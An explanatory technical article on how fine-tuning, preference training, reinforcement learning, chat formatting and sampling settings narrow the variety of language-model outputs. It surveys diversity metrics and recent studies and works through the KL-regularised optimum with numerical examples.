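# How post-training and decoding stages combine to make language model outputs more alike

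## What does it mean for a model's answers to narrow, and at which stages can it happen?

In research on language models, homogenization means that outputs become more alike. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same request can therefore produce a different answer each time. How much the answers vary depends largely on what developers do after pretraining, the long first round of training in which the model learns to continue text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through several shorter rounds called post-training. The assistant's answers usually vary much less than the base model's.

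Jokes show this clearly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints five replies to a request for a joke about coffee, and in all five the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. An earlier paper, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), found that 25 puns made up about 90% of the jokes collected from ChatGPT, and the top four made up more than half. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four assistants for a story 20,000 times without specifying a topic. At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and 51.2% had a lighthouse.

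None of these collections includes a base model, so on their own they cannot show that post-training caused the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave the same prompts to base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the end of each training stage. For each of 500 creative-writing prompts, the researchers drew 16 stories from the base model and 16 from Think, the finished version that reasons before it answers. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones and Think's to 2.6. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of pairings.

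Short factual questions give a similar result. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the assistant's formed 3.58. When Liu sampled ten answers about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten were rewordings of the same claim, that the seeds pass through harmlessly.

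### From base model to reader

Olmo 3 Think is a convenient example of the pipeline because its training recipe is public. The base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens of text. The next stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, here about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models.

In the next stage, preference training, human raters or a judge model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the kind of answer they preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to those comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses with roughly 200,000 pairs, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the model for moving away from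 an earlier copy of itself, called the reference policy.

Recent pipelines add another reinforcement learning stage besides RLHF, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's developers ran this stage on about 105,000 prompts and left out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

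The chat format and the sampling settings can also narrow a model's answers, without changing its weights. The chat format wraps a user's request in markers that show who is speaking and where the reply begins. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) gave base models a short opening in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", and the range of likely continuations dropped without any further training. The sampling settings are applied last. Temperature (T) raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Nucleus (top-p) sampling discards everything outside the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A developer can change either setting immediately, without rerunning a training stage.

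This order is conventional, but some recipes depart from it. Olmo 3's Instruct model, which answers without reasoning first, starts its fine-tuning from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The data used for SFT may also be quite different from one paper to another, so a claim that SFT narrows output by some amount describes the effect of one set of examples on one starting model.

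### Three things called homogenization

Most of the measurements above concern repeated answers to one prompt. Researchers also use the word for similarity across prompts, where a model reuses the same material for different requests, and for similarity between different models' answers.

Character names illustrate narrowing across prompts. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages, some from written prompts and some from images. They computed the chance that two characters picked at random share a first name. Under ordinary prompting it averaged 7.3%, about what a pool of 14 equally common names would give. A model could vary its plot every time and still reuse the same few names. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Kirk and co-authors in which RLHF reduced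 variety both within and across prompts. But the scores Karouzos and colleagues report, like most in this literature, measure variety within each prompt and average it over many prompts.

Evidence about similarity between models is more disputed. Hamilton and Mimno found nearly all of their recurring story words in all four assistants, although the favourite names differed between assistants. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined homogeneity within and between models on open-ended requests from real users. Their best-known example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example using visualisation, spectral analysis, clustering and labels from a language model, and none of the four supported the two-cluster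 description. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a baseline that makes any two metaphors about time look similar. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection to the baseline applies less to a comparison of two checkpoints on identical prompts, because the shared topic shifts both scores in the same direction.

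Each model's answers can narrow without different models becoming more alike. Two models that each give a single fixed answer match only if it is the same answer. Convergence becomes likely when post-training pushes each model towards the answers its base model already gave most often, and the base models were trained on similar text.

### Counting answers

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose a prompt has exactly four good answers, A, B, C and D, all of equal quality, and a base model gives them with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is:

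H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The exponential of the entropy, e^1.28 = 3.60, is the effective number of answers. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a fair die. This model is as unpredictable as a hypothetical die with 3.60 equally likely faces. Four equally likely answers would score 4, and a model that always gave A would score 1. The base model in the example already gives one answer more often than the others, but this lowers its effective number of answers by only a tenth from the maximum of 4.

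Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked an assistant to name a US state and got California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. That works out to 1.23 effective states out of 50.

Collision probability, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues apply to names, is closely related to entropy. It is the probability that two independent draws match, which in the four-answer example is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30. Squaring gives extra weight to the common answers, so collision probability depends mostly on them, while entropy is also sensitive to the loss of a rare answer like D.

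### What the measures pick up and what they miss

To measure narrowing in real answers, researchers have to decide when two stories count as the same, and existing measures use different criteria.

Embedding distance, also called SBERT after the family of sentence encoders it uses, is the average cosine distance between the vectors for each pair of outputs. A score of 0 means the encoder detects no difference between the outputs, and a score near 1 means they are very dissimilar. The score depends mostly on topic, so two essays that take opposite sides of one question can have a small distance between them. No fixed score marks the point where answers to a single prompt have become too similar.

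The Vendi score uses the same vectors to calculate an effective number of distinct outputs. One builds the table of similarities between all K outputs, divides it by K, finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, and computes exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to K, when they are all unrelated. If A, B, C and D were completely unrelated texts and a sample contained them in the proportions 40:30:20:10, the Vendi score would be 3.60, the same as the effective number of answers. Any resemblance among the four would lower it. Because the two scores share an encoder, agreement between them is weak confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

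Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures how varied the wording is in a set of outputs. It counts the different sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from random draws of the same length, so that length alone does not change the score. Like other measures of n-gram variety, it does not measure meaning, so ten paraphrases of one idea can score very well.

Entailment-based diversity (NLI, for natural language inference) uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is neutral. The score is near 0 when outputs imply each other, near 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. It detects disagreement that embeddings obscure. But on contested questions, a high score could reflect a real range of views or a model contradicting itself, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which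 explained their scores. Because the classifier works on single sentences, they paired sentences by position, so two outputs that tell the same plot in a different order may look unrelated.

Liu uses the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which every sampled answer falls into one group. It was 1.0% for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% for the assistant. Answers can narrow a good deal while this rate stays low. In the four-answer example, ten draws would all agree about once in 9,000 tries. If A's probability rose to 0.70 and the others were 0.10 each, the effective number would drop from 3.60 to 2.56, but ten draws would still all agree only 2.8% of the time.

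The rate also depends heavily on the grouping rule. On the full set of 790 questions, Liu got 40% by comparing pairs of letters and 79% by comparing embeddings. On the 200-question subset, where the letter-pair rule gave 28.5%, a strict entailment rule gave between 6% and 9%. Raising the cap on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens also lowered the rate from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions. (Liu's abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens for a larger set, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% unless the grouping rule was different.) Comparisons between models under the same grouping rule and length limit are more reliable than any single figure.

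Branching factor measures the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. Yang and colleagues calculate it by dividing the entropy of a whole output by its length and taking the exponential. In the Llama models they tested, the assistant versions had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions, and at the first few tokens it could drop from 12 to 1.2. They gave the assistants their official chat format, so these figures combine the effects of training and format.

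Averaging over length can hide variety among answers. Suppose each of the four answers is ten tokens long and the first token determines which one the model gives. The branching factor is then e^(1.28/10) = 1.14, close to the minimum of 1, even though there are still 3.60 effective answers. Synonyms, by contrast, raise the branching factor without adding any new meaning.

These differences can change the sign of a result. The table shows Karouzos and colleagues' scores for the Olmo 3 stories described earlier. The last column gives retained diversity, which is the later checkpoint's score as a percentage of the base model's.

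| Measure | Base | Think | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance (SBERT) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 37% |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 38% |
| Entailment-based diversity (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 97% |
| N-gram variety (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 348% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished model uses a wider vocabulary to say much the same thing. The embedding scores fit that reading, though a researcher who had only the n-gram score would conclude that post-training had more than tripled the variety of the stories. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may come from repetition in the base model's stories. Base models can repeat their own sentences, especially at a low temperature (0.6 here), which would lower the base model's score whatever the stories were about. The nearly flat entailment score is a reason for caution about concluding that the stories became more alike in meaning,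 because sentence by sentence the finished model's stories still conflict about as often as the base model's do.

Even for the two measures that agree, the share of variety retained depends on how it is calculated. The Vendi score cannot go below 1, so a model with no variety would still retain 14% of a score of 6.9. If we count only the part of the score above 1, Think kept 27% rather than 38%.

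### The cumulative hypothesis

The cumulative hypothesis is that the five steps between the base model and the reader (SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning, chat format and sampling) can together cause a large loss of variety even if no single step does. If each step kept 80% of the variety it received, the reader would get 0.8⁵, or 33%, of what the base model had. An engineer who checked any one step would see a modest loss and might reasonably accept it.

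The percentages retained at successive steps always multiply to the overall percentage. It is uncertain whether a step that keeps 80% after a step that removed little would also keep 80% after one that removed a lot, or would keep more because little was left to remove. The hypothesis doesn't require the steps to be equal, or every step to narrow the output. But it would poorly describe any pipeline in which one stage caused most of the narrowing, and Olmo 3 Think looks like such a case because it lost most of its embedding diversity at SFT.

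## How do fine-tuning examples and preference labels favour a few kinds of answer?

In SFT, the developer gives the model a prompt with an example answer and adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through one adjustment for four options with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same as answers A to D in the four-answer example. If the example answer is C, training raises C's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by 0.8 times the learning rate and lowers the logits of A, B and D by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times the learning rate. A's logit falls the most because A was the most likely alternative, whether or not it was a good answer. As training repeats on this example, C's probability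 approaches 1, and Li and colleagues object that nothing in the loss stops the process earlier.

The more varied the fine-tuning examples are, the more varied the model's answers will be. Suppose the same prompt appears many times in the training set, with A as the answer in 40% of cases, B in 30%, C in 20% and D in 10%. The average adjustment to each option is its share of the examples minus the model's current probability for it, so it is zero once the two match. Cross-entropy is also lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. Most SFT sets, however, have only one answer per prompt, and the model that fits a single answer best is one that always gives it. Some variety survives because training stops before that point and because similar prompts come with different answers.

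In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an answer is about from how it is written. Developers use SFT mainly to change the writing, so that replies are helpful and well organised, but the model learns to imitate the subject matter too. If the example stories use only a handful of plots, the model learns those plots along with the good formatting. In their fine-tuning runs, models that fit held-out post-training data more closely produced less varied output, as did models trained on more examples.

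They also compared the released base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and they measured variety as the entropy of these labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants mostly wrote less varied ones. Larger models fit the post-training data more closely, which would explain the reversal. However, the released assistants had also been through preference training, so SFT may not be the whole cause.

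A fine-tuned model can also exaggerate a pattern in its examples. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on human feedback to comment on essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the fine-tuned models' comments.

### Is fine-tuning biased towards collapse?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that it is not. They compare a model with the population it should imitate by using the collision gap, which is the model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) minus the population's. A positive gap means the model repeats itself too often, and a negative gap means its answers are too varied. They also report the ratio of the two probabilities, R, which is 1 when the model has the right amount of variety.

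A population whose answers are split as in the four-answer example has a collision probability of 0.30. A model that gives A 70% of the time and each of the other three answers 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.52. The gap is 0.22 and R is 1.73.

Averaged over many training runs, the gap between next-token distributions has three parts:

average gap = variance + squared bias + 2 p·b

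Here p is the population's distribution and b is the average error of the trained models. Variance between runs always adds to the gap, so even models with no average error would repeat themselves slightly too often. For example, if the true split between two answers is 50:50 and two runs learn 60:40 and 40:60, they are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Squared bias is never negative, so it can't reduce the gap. The last part can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the population's common answers, as a model that starts out spreading its answers too evenly would. The total gap can therefore be positive or negative.

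Skobelev and colleagues then prove a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(population) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(population ‖ model)

C is the collision probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is how far the model's average cross-entropy loss on the population's answers exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach. A collision concerns a pair of answers, so the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the gap is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The theorem assumes two independent draws for a fixed prompt and a similarity score between 0 and 1, and it holds for any training method. In the example above, the divergence is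 0.24 nats, so the gap is at most 0.49.

The limit is much less useful for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens. The theorem then limits the gap to 1.41, which rules nothing out because no gap can exceed 1.

Their experiments found both kinds of error. They fine-tuned four small assistants, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each, on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the four started with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey. However, fine-tuning on only a little data could increase the error. Qwen3.5-2B started near 1 and rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before it recovered. On programs that people had written for coding problems, both Qwen models were initially too varied and both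 Gemma models too repetitive, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four towards 1. The researchers also trained 10,000 tiny models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The models that started from random weights were too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sample sizes.

More data brought Skobelev and colleagues' models closer to human variety but made Springer and colleagues' models less varied. These results are compatible because the training data differed. The surveys contain many people's answers to the same question, so a model that fits them well learns how people differ. A typical instruction set has a narrower range of content than the base model, so fitting it closely narrows the model's output to that range. Cross-entropy can produce both results without favouring narrow answers. The theorem likewise guarantees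 only that a well-fitted model will be about as varied as the source of its examples, and for many SFT sets that source is one or two other models.

### Examples written by other models

Training a model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) is a form of distillation. The teacher is usually a finished assistant that has already lost variety in its own post-training, so the student learns from less varied answers. The student also learns the effect of the settings used to sample the teacher, which the developer could have changed at any time but which now becomes part of the student's weights. Suppose the teacher is the base model from the four-answer example, and a single token decides between its answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the proportions from 40:30:20:10 to 53:30:13:3, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.60 to 2.94. A student that fits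 these samples perfectly will have 2.94 effective answers even at a temperature of 1.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, tested this with small models. They treated a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the source of all text, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million of its samples, and then trained 135-million-parameter students on text the teacher generated at several temperatures. They measured precision as the average log-likelihood of the student's text under the source model, and recall as the average log-likelihood of the source model's text under the student. For both, values closer to zero are better.

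| What the student learned from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The source model directly | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| The teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| The teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

With a more selective teacher, the student wrote text that was more typical of the source but covered less of what the source could write. This trade-off often suits a small model that cannot represent everything. Cha and Cho tested it only in pretraining, but they expect it to hold in post-training too.

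Olmo 3 gives partial evidence that the mix of teachers matters. Its Instruct model is made by putting the narrowed Think checkpoint through a further round of SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that this round recovered a median of 40% of the lost embedding diversity. They credit the examples, which came from several sources instead of two teachers. The new examples also left out reasoning traces and added function calls, so the number of teachers was not the only change. The reasoning format seems to matter little, because preventing the Think model from reasoning before it answered did not restore the variety.

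A student model can end up with less diverse outputs than its teacher. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher that had gone through five passes of SFT still had fairly high entropy, but its student lost much of its diversity. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could cause this when a model learns from its own correct answers. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. The model slightly favoured one block at first, so that block supplied more of the correct samples, and training on those samples raised the probability of nearby actions. The model ended up choosing actions only from that block, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

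### The chat format

SFT examples usually include chat markers, and models learn to associate these markers with the kind of answer that follows. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five assistants nine tasks, including everyday questions, story completion and book recommendations. They sent each request once in the full chat format and once as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For example, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one dataset, the embedding distance between its answers was 0.19 with the chat format and 0.38 without it.

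The exact markers do not seem to matter much. Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless strings or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", and both versions gave less variety than the bare instruction. With the chat format, entropy was lower from early in the answer, which suggests that the model settled on a kind of reply in its opening words. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that an opening such as "Sure" reduces variety even in a base model.

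Some of the variety that returns without the chat format is probably of little use. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chat-formatted examples and tested it with and without the format. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same data without chat markers.

| Model and prompt | Story variety (embedding distance) | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
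| Base model | not reported | 26% | 18% |
| Chat training, chat prompt | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Chat training, bare prompt | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare training, bare prompt | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Without its chat markers, the chat-trained model scored about as low as the base model on maths and instruction-following. Its stories may have varied more partly because it was no longer following the prompt. The copy trained without chat markers is better evidence that the format itself reduces variety. Its stories were nearly as varied as those the chat-trained model wrote without markers, and it followed instructions as well as that model did with them. The result comes from one small model and did not hold on every task. The copy's book recommendations were less varied than the chat-trained model's, and it scored lower on coding.

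### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Preference training learns from comparisons, so it can narrow a model even when the SFT examples were varied. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters have a typicality bias: when two answers are equally good, they tend to choose the one that reads more like ordinary text. The proposal draws on psychological research in which people liked familiar things more and judged statements truer when they were easy to process. In the model, the reward for answer y to prompt x is:

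r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

The first term is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will also learn the bias. The bias matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally useful and familiarity can decide which one labellers prefer.

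To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness, they estimated α at 0.46 and 0.49, respectively.

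The regression behind these values used each answer's average log-likelihood per token, whereas the equation above uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. In the regression, an α of 0.57 means that an advantage of one nat per token adds 0.57 to the log-odds of winning. For two answers of 200 tokens, that advantage totals 200 nats, so the equivalent α in the equation is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. Putting 0.57 directly into a formula about whole answers, such as the sharpening exponent 1 + α/β, would overstate the bias 200-fold for answers of this length. If the answers differ in length, no single conversion is right for all of them.

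In these estimates, more typical answers won more often, but typicality may not be the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and tone, and a clearer answer may also be more predictable. Length could also explain the result, since the regression had no term for it. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more text comes before them, so long answers tend to look more typical per token, and raters may prefer long answers for other reasons.

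Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched on correctness and a base model may give correct answers a higher probability. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the preferences come from GPT-4 rather than people.

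### Do model judges acquire the same taste?

Developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. If post-training made those models more likely to choose predictable text, each round of model judging could make the next generation of models write less varied text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every checkpoint wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

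Training made the writing more predictable but hardly changed how the models judged stories. Scored by the other family's base model, stories from the trained OLMo-2 checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. With length held fixed, a story that was one nat per token more predictable than the other in its pair was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be picked as better when the OLMo-2 base model judged, and 6.9 points more likely when the finished model did. The estimates for Zephyr slightly favoured the less predictable story at every stage. Allowing for sampling error, training could have increased the preference for predictable stories by at most 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

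This is evidence against a strong feedback loop between judges and writers, at least in small models, but it doesn't test typicality bias in people because no human raters took part in the main study. A model could also have the bias before any post-training. When models were asked which story was better, only the OLMo-2 base model's preference for predictable stories differed clearly from zero. That preference was weaker than the human one in HelpSteer, where an α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 percentage points per nat when the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, although those raters were judging assistants' answers, not stories.

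The design also makes it hard to tell whether a judge preferred predictable writing or better-trained models, because each pair compared stories from two training stages and the more predictable story usually came from the later one. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs of stories from a single model that differed only in predictability, but could not do so without damaging some of the stories. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six, and three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Some of the HelpSteer effect could likewise come from raters avoiding faults that also make text surprising.

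Post-training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges gave more weight to length than their base models had, and they no longer reliably preferred a story to a scrambled copy of itself. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Training on labels from such judges could still narrow a model's range of answers, for instance towards long ones, even if the judges don't favour predictable text.

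### One ranking from divided raters

Raters also disagree, and a standard reward model has to give each answer a single score. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements in preference datasets came from causes such as vague requests and differences in taste about style. The usual method, however, treats disagreement as random error around one correct ranking.

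That method fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen candidate. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result when raters differ in ways the training data does not record.

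Suppose raters compare four jokes. A majority of 55% rank them, from best to worst, as dark joke, good pun, weak pun, absurd joke. The other 45% swap the dark joke and the absurd joke.

| Joke | Average win rate against the others | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Good pun | 0.67 | 2 |
| Dark joke | 0.55 | 3 |
| Absurd joke | 0.45 | 0 |
| Weak pun | 0.33 | 1 |

The good pun gets the highest reward because everyone ranks it second, even though most raters prefer the dark joke. Critics of the Borda rule have long objected that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The dark joke would then come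 first, and the absurd joke, the favourite of 45% of raters, would come last. Either way, the model learns from a single ranking, although the raters were split between two favourites. How much less often it then produces the lower-ranked jokes depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The winner also depends on which candidates the raters see. Without the weak pun, the dark joke would have the best average, 0.55 against the good pun's 0.50. Candidates usually come from a language model, often one that SFT has narrowed, and may include many near-identical answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-copies can change the rewards even when nobody's preferences have changed. A narrow SFT model can therefore affect the preference stage in two ways, as its starting point and as the source of the answers that raters compare.

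Pooling raters' labels could also make a weak typicality bias more important. Differences in taste between raters partly cancel out in the average, but a slight preference for familiar text that most raters share does not.

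## Does the KL penalty narrow the output or protect its variety?

RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the KL divergence from that policy, multiplied by a weight β. Researchers disagree about its effect on variety. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame it for the loss of minority answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, a model's concentration on a few answers. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the trained model with different baselines.

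### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence.

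To find the best policy, start by writing r(y) as β ln e^(r(y)/β), which is the same number. The two sums then combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not usually add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective becomes J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z. Since Z does not depend on π, training can change only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

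Rewards enter this formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and C earns 0.2 more reward than each of the others.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Effective number of answers |
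|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 38% | 29% | 23% | 10% | 3.63 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 18% | 13% | 65% | 4% | 2.69 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.002% | 1.00 |

The same small advantage in reward has little effect at β = 1 but eliminates nearly all the other answers at β = 0.02. Variety rises slightly at β = 1 because the reward happens to favour one of the less common answers.

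### From a majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum implies when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards satisfy

p / (1 − p) = e^(r(y) − r(y′))

In the optimum, the odds of y against y′ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β). That factor is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β:

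π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues write this more compactly as π ∝ π_ref p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer a given answer. If 80% of raters prefer y, the raters' odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the model's odds become 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1, so it should give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 the odds would be 4¹⁰⁰ to 1.

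The four jokes from the discussion of divided raters are an example with more than two answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to those raters' preferences gives rewards of about 0.53 for the good pun, 0.16 for the dark joke, −0.16 for the absurd joke and −0.53 for the weak pun. If the reference policy produces all four equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the good pun 98% of the time and the dark joke 2%, even though the good pun was no rater's favourite.

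Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to many answers by defining p as the share of raters who like an answer best. If the reference policy gave every answer equal probability, the model at β = 1 would then produce each answer in proportion to its first-place votes. The extension assumes that one set of rewards can explain all the raters' choices, which fails when raters split into groups with opposing preferences. In the joke example, the optimal policy at β = 1 still produces the good pun 39% of the time, although it got no first-place votes.

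Their formula also predicts less narrowing than they suggest when raters are nearly indifferent. They argue that a model trained this way would use one of two synonyms almost every time, even if raters had no strong preference. If raters are evenly split, both synonyms earn the same reward, and the optimal model uses them in the same proportions as before training. If raters are split 51/49 and the model started out using both equally, its usage shifts to 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01. The claim about synonyms therefore holds only if the penalty is very weak or raters have a clearer preference.

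### Adding typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues put their typicality bias into the same optimum. Their reward is the answer's real usefulness plus α ln π_ref(y), so the multiplier e^(r/β) splits into two factors, e^(r_true/β) and π_ref^(α/β). The second factor combines with the π_ref already in the formula:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. Any α above zero makes the sharpening exponent γ greater than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already common. If α equals β, γ is 2, which reduces the four-answer example from 3.60 effective answers to 2.94, the same narrowing as a temperature of 0.5 produced.

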